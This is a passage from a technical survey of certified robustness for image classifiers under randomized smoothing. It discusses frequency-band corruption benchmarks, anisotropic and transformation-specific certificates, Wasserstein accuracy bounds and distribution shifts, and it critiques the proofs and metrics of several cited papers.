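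AutoAugment and AugMix do relatively well at low frequencies, but at high frequencies AutoAugment does about as badly as plain Gaussian training. On CIFAR-10-F, the curves for AugMix and Gaussian training, both with a consistency penalty, cross in the middle of the spectrum. Their ranking therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of frequencies, which could explain some of the changes in ranking between the older sets. On CIFAR-100-F, both kinds of Gaussian training do worse compared with the augmentations.

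FourierMix with HCR shows no marked preference for any band, according to Sun and colleagues. Its average lead over AugMix with HCR is larger here than on the other benchmarks:

| Lead of FourierMix over AugMix, both with HCR | Original set (C) | Second set (C̄) | Band-limited set (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 6.6% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.8% | 7.6% | 16.0% |

FourierMix's lead is largest on CIFAR-10-F, a benchmark introduced in the same paper. The paper argues that FourierMix cannot have overfitted to CIFAR-10-F, because the two use different formulas and produce different visual patterns. Those differences are real, but both methods scale their disturbance to the image's own spectrum, and Mintun and colleagues showed that an augmentation can resemble a corruption without sharing its formula. Their distance measure could settle the question, but nobody appears to have applied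 it to FourierMix and CIFAR-10-F.

On ImageNet-C̄, FourierMix with augmentation consistency has a higher average ACR than noise consistency, 0.413 against 0.395, but the whole lead comes from two corruptions. Its ACR is 0.544 against 0.395 under brown noise, and 0.227 against 0.113 under plasma noise, a cloud-like pattern. On the other eight corruptions, FourierMix averages slightly lower, at 0.421 against 0.430.

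The power of brown noise falls as 1/f², like that of a photograph, so the noise is close to what FourierMix adds to its training images. This resemblance alone does not explain why the gain under brown noise was only 5% on CIFAR-10-C̄. The ImageNet version uses larger phase shifts, which may make its training images noisier and the resemblance closer.

The 11.8% lead on CIFAR-10-F is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of corruption. The gain is still useful to someone who expects low-frequency noise in use, since they should want a classifier trained on something similar.

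### Is equal norm an equal test?

At a given severity, the noise has the same norm in every set, so the frequency bands are comparable by that measure, but they may not be comparable by others.

Smoothing noise is weaker in low-frequency bands because fewer waves fit into them. By a rough count of the waves in each band, smoothing noise at σ = 0.25 has a norm of 1.1 at about one cycle and 4.2 at about fifteen. Added noise of norm 8 concentrated in one band is therefore about seven times as strong as the smoothing noise used in training at one cycle, but only about twice as strong at fifteen. The low-frequency sets thus take a smoothed classifier further from anything it was trained on, whichever frequencies it relies on.

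The order is reversed when noise is measured relative to the photograph. A photograph's total power in a band one cycle wide falls roughly as 1/f, so relative to the image content in the same band, noise of equal norm is about fifteen times as powerful at fifteen cycles as at one. No choice of norm makes the bands equal on both scales, so the depth of a dip is hard to interpret without knowing which scale matters. Comparing training methods within the same band avoids this problem.

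The narrow range of norms is another limitation. Averaging over norms of 8, 10 and 12 gives one smooth curve for strong noise, but mild noise in a single band goes untested. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) shows how much results can change with severity. It compares more than 20 training methods on handwritten digits with ten levels of Gaussian noise. At level 4, the best small networks trained with a method called CAD reached 94.1% accuracy, ahead of 93.2% for Mixup. At level 5, the same Mixup networks led by 84.1% to 78.7%. These networks were not certified, but the ranking of certified ones could also depend on severity.

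Added noise also differs from fog because it does not lower the image's contrast. CIFAR-10-F therefore isolates the effect of frequency better than CIFAR-10-C, but it is a poor predictor of certificate size in real fog.

### Masking a band and removing it

In critical-band masking, an older method from vision science, the experimenter adds noise to one frequency band and increases its strength until recognition fails, so the norm doesn't have to be fixed in advance. The observer depends on the bands where a little noise is enough to prevent recognition.

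Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, compared 14 people with 76 networks. They turned 1,100 ImageNet photographs grey and reduced their contrast to 20%, so that strong noise would not push pixels beyond black or white. They then added noise at four strengths in seven bands, each an octave wide (its highest frequency is twice its lowest). People and networks sorted the pictures into sixteen categories. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, then fitted a bell curve through the seven thresholds. The curve gives the centre and width of the observer's "channel", the range of frequencies used for recognition.

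People had a channel about one octave wide, the same as for reading letters. The networks' channels were two to four times as wide, so noise at frequencies that people ignore can still cause a network to make errors. Adversarial training made the networks more robust to attacks but widened their channels further. Among the adversarially trained networks, the width, centre and peak sensitivity of the channel together explained 66% of the variation in robustness. This is a correlation, and later experiments that trained networks to rely on chosen bands give reason for caution about treating it as causal.

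The same procedure would suit smoothed classifiers. One could report how much noise in each band halves the certified accuracy at a given radius, instead of the ACR at a fixed norm. No such measurement seems to exist. It would also need larger images than CIFAR's, because people are typically most sensitive at 28 to 56 cycles per image, and a 32-pixel image can hold at most 16 cycles across its width.

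Filtering tests, such as those of Yin and colleagues, remove a frequency band instead of adding noise to it. Removing a band shows whether a classifier needs the information in it, while adding noise shows whether misleading information in that band can cause errors. The two tests can give different results. For example, Kihara and colleagues found that their network performed well without high-frequency detail but was vulnerable to noise in the bands it relied on.

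Low-pass filtering is probably a less informative test of a smoothed classifier than high-pass filtering. The Gaussian noise added to the images before the vote already hides most fine detail, so removing that detail should change little. High-pass filtering removes the broad shapes that noise-trained networks seem to depend on. However, it also removes most of the image's contrast, so a small certificate afterwards could result from losing either the shapes or the contrast.

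### ImageNet and newer benchmarks

In 2022, Sun and colleagues planned an ImageNet version of their band-limited sets, based on a representative subset of ImageNet, but it does not seem to have been released. *FourierMix* (Sun, Mehra et al., 2022), the public release of their code and data, includes only the CIFAR sets, CIFAR-10-F and CIFAR-100-F. No other group appears to have published results on these sets, so the finding that FourierMix has no marked spectral bias comes only from one team's measurements on small images.

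Researchers who need to test frequency bands on ImageNet build their own tests. Kihara and colleagues added noise at eleven centre frequencies and compared 34-layer networks. In the highest band, accuracy fell by 29.6 percentage points for an ordinary network, 16.2 for one trained with Gaussian noise and 1.5 for an adversarially trained one. On images with rotated colours, however, the adversarially trained network was 11 points less accurate than the ordinary one. None of these networks had certificates, but their ranking in the highest band is consistent with the high ACR of smoothed classifiers at high frequencies.

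Newer general benchmarks have moved away from frequency. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests models on unfamiliar images, because the huge web datasets used to train current models already contain blur, noise, fog and JPEG artefacts. They designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and a third brightens and darkens it in a checkerboard pattern. The set has more than 130,000 images in sixteen broad classes.

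LAION-C is farther from a large web image collection than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 versus 40 on a standard measure of distance between image collections. Models with nearly the same scores on ImageNet-C differ widely on LAION-C, where the best models match or beat the best of 19 human observers.

This objection matters for the latest smoothed classifiers, which put a denoiser in front of a large pretrained model. If that model was trained on foggy and blurred photographs, a good result on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C does not show that the classifier's certificates would hold under an unfamiliar corruption. The older certified networks were trained only on CIFAR or ImageNet images, so the corruptions were new to them. LAION-C would be a stricter test for the large models, but its distortions mix many frequencies and cover parts of the object, so it could show that a certificate had shrunk but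 not which frequency band was responsible.

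## Can a certificate cover the corruption itself?

An ordinary certificate does not cover the change from a clear photograph to a foggy one. Researchers have tried to cover such changes in three ways. Some reshape the smoothing noise so the guarantee extends further in some directions than others. Some smooth over the settings of a known corruption, such as the strength of a blur, instead of over pixel values. Others prove a lower bound on accuracy over a whole shifted data set instead of guarantees for individual images. Each approach can cover some changes far larger than an ordinary certified radius, but only if someone can describe the change in advance.

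### From a ball to an ellipsoid

Ordinary smoothing noise has the same strength in every direction, so the region it certifies is a ball. Gaussian noise can also have a different strength in each direction, which a covariance matrix Σ describes. Such noise equals Σ^(1/2)ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and

f(x + Σ^(1/2)ε) = f(Σ^(1/2)[Σ^(−1/2)x + ε]).

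The square brackets contain a rescaled image with ordinary noise. The standard radius formula with σ = 1 therefore applies in the rescaled space, where a perturbation δ of the original image becomes Σ^(−1/2)δ. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer whenever

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The perturbations that meet this condition fill an ellipsoid. If the noise is equally strong in every direction (Σ = σ²I), the ellipsoid is the familiar ball of radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) proves the same guarantee differently, by limiting how fast the smoothed classifier's scores can change.

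Because the Fourier transform preserves Euclidean distance, one can also choose the noise level separately for each frequency. If the noise has standard deviation s(f) at spatial frequency f, the guarantee covers a single added wave of that frequency up to a norm of s(f)Φ⁻¹(p_A). More noise at low frequencies, where smoothed classifiers are weak, raises this limit there. But it also hides more of the image, which lowers p_A and pulls the limit down at every frequency. For example, if doubling the low-frequency noise from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers p_A from 0.99 to 0.9, the limit at low frequencies rises only from 0.58 to 0.64, while at all other frequencies, where the noise stays at 0.25, it falls from 0.58 to 0.32.

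How far p_A falls depends on how many directions need the extra noise. The following estimates for CIFAR-10 images are original analysis, not published results. An even brightness shift of 0.1 has a norm of 5.5, but it lies in a single direction. At p_A = 0.99, covering it takes noise with a standard deviation of 2.4 in that direction. This noise randomly brightens or darkens the whole picture by about 0.043, or 11 grey levels out of 255, which should hardly affect recognition.

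Patchy haze is much harder to cover. A grey pattern made of waves with up to four cycles across the image has 49 components. To cover every such pattern up to a norm of 5.5, the noise needs a standard deviation of 2.4 in each of the 49 directions, so its norm is typically about 17. The contrast of a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of only about 14, if its pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. The noise would hide the broad shapes on which smoothed classifiers seem to depend, so a p_A of 0.99 is not realistic. It is also discouraging that Yin and colleagues trained on fog noise and did not improve accuracy in fog.

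### Noise that varies from pixel to pixel

Smoothing with unequal noise is called anisotropic smoothing. The published methods vary the noise between pixels rather than between frequencies. For each test image, Eiras and colleagues search for the noise strength at each pixel that maximizes the ellipsoid's volume. On CIFAR-10, with base classifiers trained on Gaussian noise, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 51% when smoothing used the training noise. It rose to 62% when they chose one σ per image and to 77% when they chose a strength for each pixel. The radius here is that of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid.

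Choosing the noise separately for each image is not sound by itself, because a neighbouring image might get different noise. Eiras and colleagues therefore store every certified region in memory and compare new inputs with them. In their reported results, the procedure abstains if two regions overlap. The search slows as more images arrive, and they recommend the method for offline use.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, Hong and Hong (2022) replace the search with a small network that reads the image and produces a noise strength and an average offset for each pixel. They report that the radius at which certified accuracy falls to 20% grew from 1.10 to 2.96 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.92 to 3.73 on ImageNet. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to other noise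 distributions and distance measures. Their version, UCAN, reached a certified accuracy of 65% at radius 2.25 on CIFAR-10, compared with 23% for the best earlier method in their tables.

These large gains rest on a proof that keeps the noise fixed while the image changes. UCAN computes that noise from the clean image, but a deployed classifier receives only the changed image. It would therefore compute different noise, and the proof does not cover this case. Hong and colleagues argue that a certificate always belongs to one clean input, and that holding the noise fixed keeps the proof sound. Their argument is mathematically correct, but it describes a classifier that needs the clean image to run, and that image is unavailable after a corruption.

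UCAN also has two versions that avoid this problem by using the same noise for all images. One uses a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre, and the other learns a pattern for the whole data set. They clearly increased the volume of the certified region but enlarged the certified radius only slightly, and the fixed pattern lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

However, the volume of the certified region is a poor guide to robustness in fog. Papers on anisotropic smoothing convert this volume to an average radius by multiplying Φ⁻¹(p_A) by the geometric mean of the noise strengths in all directions. Ten times as much noise in 49 of the 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image raises that mean by less than 4%. The largest ball inside the certified ellipsoid would not grow, because the direction with the least noise determines the ball's size. A method could therefore extend its guarantee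 tenfold along every broad haze pattern and barely improve either score. A fair test would measure how far the guarantee extends in the direction of the corruption.

No one appears to have published a test that shapes smoothing noise by spatial frequency and certifies the result on common corruptions. Such a test would need no new theory, since Eiras and colleagues' guarantee holds for any invertible covariance matrix. They used only matrices with independent noise at each pixel, to save computation. Noise that is independent at each frequency would take about as little computation, because the Fourier transform quickly converts it to pixel values.

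### Frequencies of a three-dimensional shape

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2026) presents FreqCert, a method that does work in the frequency domain, though on point clouds instead of photographs. A point cloud is a set of positions in space, such as those a laser scanner records from the surface of an object. FreqCert splits the cloud by frequency and takes a vote across the parts.

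Points do not lie on a regular grid, so the ordinary Fourier transform does not apply. FreqCert instead links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer points. The resulting network has waves of its own, some that vary slowly over the shape and some that change sharply between neighbours. FreqCert keeps the 128 slowest waves and finds which one each point responds to most strongly. It then draws 32 overlapping samples of 128 points, each weighted towards a different band of frequencies. A classifier labels every sample, and FreqCert returns the majority label.

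The certificate is supposed to follow from counting how many samples a perturbation can affect. A small movement of the points should change the dominant frequency of only a few of them, and each point belongs to a limited number of samples. If all 32 samples initially give the same prediction, the majority prediction stays the same as long as no more than 15 change. On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects, Zhou and colleagues report some certified accuracy up to a perturbation norm of about 0.12, while randomized smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02. They tested smoothing only with σ = 0.5, which is very strong noise for objects whose points lie within a distance of 1 from the centre.

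The proof in the preprint's appendix has gaps, so these radii do not yet count as certificates. One step requires 2x + x² to be smaller than x/2, which is false for every positive x. In another, the square root of the number of waves moves from the denominator to the numerator. With 128 waves, correcting that error alone would make the main radius 64 times smaller. The proof also relies on the classifier's answer for a sample staying the same if the sample keeps the same points, but those points have moved, and the classifier may label them differently.

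Zhou and colleagues tested FreqCert against deliberate attacks, not common corruptions. Its reported certified accuracy fell faster on real scanned objects, which have noise and missing parts, than on computer-designed ones. Voting over frequency bands might still work for photographs, where a corruption confined to one band would spoil only some of the votes. Fog and reduced contrast would be difficult to handle because they affect many bands at once.

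### Certifying the settings of a known corruption

A brightness shift or a rotation is set by a single number but can move an image a long way in Euclidean distance. A brightness shift of 0.4 on an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a Euclidean norm of 155. In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) used random brightness changes of up to 40% to cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. Their method, transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), certifies a range of settings instead of a distance between images.

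The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, applies the transformation to each with a random setting, and takes a majority vote. The proof requires that applying the transformation twice be equivalent to applying it once with some other setting. Li and colleagues call such transformations resolvable. Brightening an image by 0.2 then only shifts the centre of the random settings by 0.2, just as an adversarial perturbation shifts the centre of the noisy copies in ordinary smoothing.

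Brightness is the simplest case because two shifts in a row equal a single shift by their sum. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of s, the certificate covers every shift smaller than sΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is the single-direction case of the ellipsoid. With s = 0.3, for example, a p_A of just over 0.91 is enough to cover shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction.

Contrast factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the random factors are drawn from a log-normal distribution. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.3, covering a reduction to 60% contrast requires a p_A of about 0.956, and covering a reduction to 50% requires about 0.99. The vote doesn't add the heavy pixel noise that obscures low-contrast images in ordinary smoothing. However, a guarantee about contrast doesn't protect against changes to individual pixels.

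Gaussian blur also adds up, if one measures it by the squared width of the blur. A blur can only increase, however, and Li and colleagues found that an exponential distribution of settings works better than a Gaussian one. The reason is easy to derive. Let the random blur have mean m, and suppose the image arrives with a blur of a. The total blur is now never less than a, and above a each value is e^(a/m) times as likely as before. The other classes had a combined share of 1 − p_A of the votes, and this share can grow by at most the same factor. Class A therefore keeps its majority as long as

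a < m ln(1/[2(1 − p_A)]).

At p_A = 0.9 the certificate reaches 1.61m, compared with 1.28m for Gaussian settings with the same standard deviation. At p_A = 0.99, the figures are 3.91m and 2.33m.

Rotation does not fit the rule exactly. Rotating an image requires interpolating new pixel values, so two turns of 10 degrees do not give quite the same image as one turn of 20. Li and colleagues rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and calculate the largest Euclidean distance between the image at any angle in between and the nearest sampled image. If the ordinary certified radius at every sampled angle is larger than that distance, the prediction holds for the whole range. This method certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

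Later methods cover more transformations and combinations. *GSmooth* (2022) handles corruptions without a convenient rule, such as zoom blur, by training a second network to imitate them. It randomly varies the transformation's settings and adds noise inside that network. The guarantee depends on how well the imitation matches the real corruption. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) treats the smoothed score as a function of the settings and limits how fast the score can change, which allows it to certify combinations of resolvable transformations. The paper compares the methods on ImageNet with 50-layer networks. The table gives certified accuracy over the whole stated range, and a dash means the paper lists no result.

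| Transformation | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS | GSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −0.4 to 0.4 | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Contrast | 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% | – | 67% |
| Gaussian blur | 1 to 4 | 59% | 59% | 0% |
| Position | up to 56 pixels | 49% | 28% | 45% |
| Contrast and brightness | 0.6 to 1.4, −0.4 to 0.4 | 62% | 59% | 62% |
| Contrast and position | 0.8 to 1.2, up to 25 pixels | 9% | – | – |
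| Position, blur, brightness and contrast | up to 3 pixels, 1 to 3, −0.1 to 0.1, 0.95 to 1.05 | 20% | – | – |

Certificates for single transformations give far better results than Euclidean certificates do for changes of this size. Under reduced contrast, the Gaussian baseline of Jiachen Sun and colleagues had almost no certified radius on ImageNet. But the two kinds of certificate guarantee different things, and the classifiers in the table were trained specifically for the transformation being certified. With 500 test images, differences of one or two points between the methods mean little.

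Combinations of transformations are much harder to certify. Certified accuracy is 68% for contrast alone and 49% for position alone, but 9% for the two together, even with narrower ranges. Korzh and colleagues explain that random changes of both kinds often push the correct class below half of the vote, which makes a certificate impossible. Their procedure also has a weaker foundation than TSS because, for complicated transformations, it estimates the limit on the rate of change numerically. The stated 99.9% confidence appears to cover the vote but not that estimate.

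Clipping can break the rule that all of this depends on, because pixel values have no upper limit in the formulas but do in a stored photograph. If brightening turns part of the sky pure white, darkening the image again does not bring back the clouds.

### Corruptions learned from examples

Many corruptions have no simple formula, but it may be possible to collect examples of them. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a generative model on paired clean and corrupted images. The model learns a generator g(z, x) that corrupts a clean image x according to a short list of numbers z, the latent code. The learned set of corruptions of x consists of all images g(z, x) whose code has a norm of at most ε. Wong and Kolter built such sets for the CIFAR-10 common corruptions and for lighting changes in photographs of real rooms.

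A guarantee over a learned set is useful only if the set represents real corruptions well. Wong and Kolter measure how closely the best choice of z reproduces a real corrupted image, and they prove that good training makes this error small. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the error was 0.005. They give mean squared error per colour value as an example of a suitable measure. If that is the measure used here, the nearest generated image is typically about 3.9 away from the real one. This distance is several times the largest radius that ordinary smoothing can certify at σ = 0.25, so a proof about the generated image would not automatically extend to the real one.

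Smoothing over random codes z gives a certified radius in the space of codes. The certified vote uses corrupted versions of the clean image x, but only the corrupted image is available in practice. This makes no difference for brightness, because brightening a brightened image gives another brightened version of x. A learned generator does not necessarily have this property, so the vote on the corrupted image may differ from the one the proof covers.

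Deterministic verification avoids this difficulty. It treats the generator and the classifier as one network with input z, and checks whether any code within the chosen limits changes the classification. Bound propagation can do this in principle. The resulting proof covers the plain classifier, without a vote, for every image the generator can produce within those limits.

Such proofs still cover only small shifts. In one test with a shear shift, which slants the image, the verifier certified 76 of 100 images at size 0.1 but only 4 at size 0.2. The classifier may still be right throughout the range on the other images, because the verifier's bounds loosen as they pass through two networks and can become too loose to prove it.

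### Guaranteeing average accuracy

An operator may care less about any single photograph than about how often the classifier will be right in a foggy month. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a lower limit on accuracy for every data distribution close enough to the original one. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance. Imagine pairing the images of the original distribution D with those of the shifted distribution D̃, always with the same label, so that the average distance d within the pairs is as small as possible. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance:

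W(D, D̃) = min E[d(x₁, x₂)],

where the minimum runs over all possible pairings.

The classifier in the theorem adds random noise to its input once and answers from that single noisy copy, without a vote. If the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, then

|accuracy on D − accuracy on D̃| ≤ ψ(ε).

The function ψ bounds how much the distributions of random copies of two images can differ when the images are a given distance apart. For Gaussian pixel noise and Euclidean distance, ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2σ)) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, where erf is the error function.

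The proof starts with a pair of images at distance d, for which the probability of a correct answer differs by at most ψ(d). Averaging over the pairs bounds the difference in accuracy by the average of ψ(d). Because ψ is concave, that average is at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

At σ = 0.25, an average shift of 0.1 gives ψ(0.1) = 0.159, so accuracy can fall by at most about 16 points. The limit applies to the average, so a tenth of the images could shift by 1 while the rest do not change. The possible loss rises to 68 points at an average shift of 0.5 and 95 points at 1. At 8, the mildest noise level in CIFAR-10-F, it is effectively 100 points, so the certificate guarantees nothing. Keeping the possible loss to 16 points at that shift would require σ = 20, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

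Kumar and colleagues therefore measure distance in the settings of a transformation instead of in pixels. For a colour shift, the settings are three exponents. With settings of (1, −1, 0), the shift doubles the red values, halves the green ones, leaves the blue ones unchanged, and then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The distance between two images is the norm of the smallest settings that turn one into the other. A strong colour change may add up to a pixel distance of hundreds of grey levels over the image and still be a small distance in settings.

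They tested colour shifts, changes of hue, and changes of brightness and saturation on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network. Hue is an angle, so the classifier can rotate it at random over the full circle. The shifted and unshifted images then have the same random copies, so the certified accuracy does not fall at any distance. For colour shifts, a classifier that picks one colour channel at random also keeps a constant certified accuracy, of 87.1%. In these cases, the method removes the information that the shift would have changed and relies on what remains. This method would not help with fog, because a smoothed classifier depends on the contrast and broad shading that fog disturbs.

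Their brightness change resembles a thin, even fog more than its name suggests. It adds a constant to every brightness value and then rescales the image so that the maximum stays at 1. For a grey image with an average brightness of 0.5, a setting of 1 adds 0.5 and divides by 1.5. This raises the darkest possible value from 0 to 0.33 and removes a third of the contrast.

A certificate of average accuracy also takes little computation. It needs one noisy copy per image, and the whole data set takes about as many samples as ordinary smoothing uses for a single image. With 100,000 samples, the calculation took about 25 seconds. But an operator can't use the certificate to decide which answers to trust. It also requires a limit on the average shift in future data, which nobody can measure before the data arrive.

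### Why unforeseen weather stays outside

All these guarantees depend on information that someone has to supply before the corruption occurs.

| Guarantee | What must be known in advance | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid from shaped noise | The directions in which the image will change | Large changes in directions with little noise |
| Range of settings | A formula for the corruption | Any image that the formula cannot produce |
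| Learned set of corruptions | Pairs of clean and corrupted images | Anything that the generator cannot reproduce |
| Average accuracy | A suitable distance and a limit on the average shift | Individual answers, and shifts beyond the limit |

Some fog meets these requirements. An even haze mixes every pixel with the same shade of grey or white, which is just a change of contrast and brightness. For example, multiplying all values by 0.6 and then adding 0.4 gives a picture that is 60% photograph and 40% white. If the addition comes first, the ranges in the ImageNet table above still include a mixture with 40% light grey. The 62% certified accuracy for contrast and brightness together can therefore count as a guarantee against fog that covers the whole scene evenly.

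Real fog is less regular. It drifts in patches and thickens with distance, so a far hillside loses more contrast than a nearby truck. The fog in ImageNet-C also has a random cloud pattern. A formula could include a separate haze setting for each part of the image, but the certificate would then have to cover dozens or hundreds of settings. The results for combined transformations show that certified accuracy can fall quickly with only two to four of them. Treating the whole pattern as unknown would again require shaped noise, which would have to be stronger than the image's own contrast.

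A learned generator might capture such patterns with fewer settings. Training it would require pairs of photographs of the same scene in clear and foggy weather, and the guarantee would not cover snow, smoke or a dirty lens. Li and colleagues report that TSS makes classifiers more accurate on the unforeseen corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, but they measured this improvement rather than proving it.

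What the accuracy certificates of Kumar and colleagues cover depends on how the distance between images is measured. With Euclidean distance, a certificate applies to every possible corruption, but it guarantees nothing for changes as large as those caused by ordinary weather. Measuring distance by the settings of a chosen transformation gives useful guarantees, but the distance is infinite between two images that the transformation cannot turn into each other. If the transformation is a colour shift, for example, a colour-shifted photograph with a little sensor noise is infinitely far from the original. Kumar and colleagues name weather patterns as a subject for future research, and suggest that fixed distance functions like theirs may not suit such complicated shifts.

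## What happens under distribution shifts that are not corruptions?

Fog, blur and noise each change an image's spectrum, so frequency was an obvious possible explanation for why certificates shrink. But certificates also shrink under distribution shifts that leave the spectrum almost unchanged. For example, a feature that accompanied one class in training may accompany another in use, or researchers may collect new photographs by the same procedure as before.

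### Digits that swap colours

In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained classifiers to separate small digits (0 to 4) from large ones (5 to 9). In one training domain, 80% of the small digits were green and 80% of the large ones were red. In the other, both shares were 90%. The test set reversed the link, with 90% of the small digits red. A standard smoothed classifier at σ = 0.25 got 21% of the test digits right, with an ACR of 0.07. On uncoloured digits, it got 72% right, with an ACR of 0.37.

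A rule based only on colour would be right on 85% of the training digits and 10% of the test digits, so the classifier had evidently learned something close to that rule. Frequency cannot explain the failure, because the average spectrum is almost the same in training and testing. Half of the digits are red and half green in both sets, and recolouring a digit moves its spectrum from one colour channel to another without changing any amplitude. The shift changed only the link between colour and label, which cannot be detected from the images' spectra because they contain no labels.

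Most of this loss comes from wrong answers, unlike the loss in fog. On CIFAR-10, fog lowered accuracy and the mean radius of correct answers by 32% each. Here accuracy falls by 71%, while the mean radius of correct answers falls by about 35%, from 0.51 to 0.33.

Training for larger certificates does not help. With noise consistency at σ = 0.12, certified accuracy was 12.1% at radius 0 and 10.3% at radius 0.45, almost exactly what the colour rule would score. The classifier was nearly always wrong, but its predictions were very stable because a small perturbation does not turn a red digit green.

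### Features that stay predictive

The remedy that Qiao and colleagues propose, GLEAN, trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features z. The aim is to find features that predict the label equally well in every training domain, as a digit's shape does. The training loss includes a penalty from an older method called invariant risk minimization:

L = Σ_d [R_d(1) + λ R_d′(1)²].

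R_d(w) is the classification loss in domain d after all the classifier's scores have been multiplied by w, and R_d′(1) is its slope at w = 1. If the slope is not zero, rescaling the scores would lower the loss in that domain. A classifier that relies on colour cannot have zero slope in two domains where colour predicts the label at different rates. The best score for colour is a log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, where it predicts the label 80% of the time, and 2.20 where it does so 90% of the time. A classifier tuned to the first domain could lower its loss in the second by multiplying its scores by about 1.6, so it is penalised. With λ = 10,000, even a small slope produces a large penalty.

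The encoder is also a Lipschitz network with L = 1, so changing the image changes the features by at most the same distance. GLEAN adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of the pixels and takes the vote over the final layer's outputs. This gives a certified radius in feature space, and dividing that radius by L gives a certified radius for the image.

With two classes, the vote is not strictly necessary. The final layer is linear, so its decision boundary in feature space is flat, and the smoothing formula gives the exact distance from z to that boundary for any σ. The usual Lipschitz calculation gives the same distance without sampling, whereas sampling only lowers the radius and caps it at 3.8σ.

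Qiao and colleagues also tested GLEAN on two existing image collections. In CelebA, the task was to tell smiling faces from others, and blond hair replaced colour as the misleading feature. In DomainNet, the task was to tell animals from vehicles, and the misleading feature was whether the picture was clip art or a sketch. The pictures are real, but the reversal at test time is again artificial. The table's four baselines are Gaussian training, MACER, SmoothAdv and noise consistency, all at σ = 0.12. The last column is the ACR of a classifier that always gives the same answer, calculated from the balanced test sets.

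| Test set | Accuracy, baselines | Accuracy, GLEAN | Best baseline ACR | GLEAN ACR | Constant-answer ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12–27% | 64% | 0.052 | 0.247 | 0.229 |
| CelebA | 21–31% | 62% | 0.122 | 0.233 | 0.229 |
| DomainNet | 27–33% | 63% | 0.127 | 0.209 | 0.229 |

GLEAN's lead over the baselines is large, but the baselines do worse than guessing because they learned a rule that the test set reverses. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, and its ACR nearly equals GLEAN's on two of the test sets and exceeds it on the third. At σ = 0.25, its ACR is 0.476, higher than GLEAN's on all three (0.410, 0.377 and 0.275). Qiao and colleagues call the ACR the more suitable measure when curves of certified accuracy cross, but here it favours a classifier that ignores its input.

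Certified accuracy is a fairer measure. At σ = 0.12, GLEAN stays above the 50% that a constant answer would score up to a radius of 0.30 on the digits, 0.25 on CelebA and 0.15 on DomainNet. So it learned something that still works after the reversal, though its guarantees are useful only at small radii. At σ = 0.25, its 53% accuracy on DomainNet is too close to 50% to count as success.

### What GLEAN's theorem proves

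GLEAN's per-image certificate is sound for any image from any domain, whether or not the encoder found the right features, because the procedure measures the radius at the test image itself. (One of the published theorems describes noise added to the image, but the proof and the procedure add it to the features, and only that version is proved.)

The claim about new domains is much weaker. Under the theorem, two images from different domains get the same answer and the same radius if they have the same features, but this is true of any classifier because the final layer receives identical inputs. Applying the theorem to a new domain requires assuming that the encoder gives a red 3 and a green 3 the same features. The penalty encourages this but cannot guarantee it, because both training domains associate green with small digits. The proof also assumes that images with the same label are interchangeable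 under noise.

GLEAN therefore does not guarantee a minimum accuracy in a new domain, whereas the Wasserstein certificates of Kumar and colleagues do for shifts of limited size. The evidence that GLEAN found features that transfer to new domains comes from the test results.

### Newly collected photographs

*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* found that certified robustness carries over to unseen domains, but results for uncertified networks varied widely. Adversarially trained networks withstood a strong attack on 76% of PACS images in the styles they were trained on and 57% in an unseen style. On wildlife photos, the share fell from 53% to 4% when the cameras were in new locations. Visual similarity between the old and new domains was a poor predictor of how well robustness carried over.

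CIFAR-10.1 is a subtler case. Its creators collected about 2,000 new photographs by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as they could. Nobody degraded the images, yet classifiers do worse on them. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, certified the same 110-layer smoothed network on both test sets, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. These are their results for ordinary smoothing:

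| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.7% | 65.0% | 17% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.3 | 55.3% | 39.1% | 29% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | 39.2% | 24.0% | 39% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.7 | 24.0% | 11.9% | 50% |

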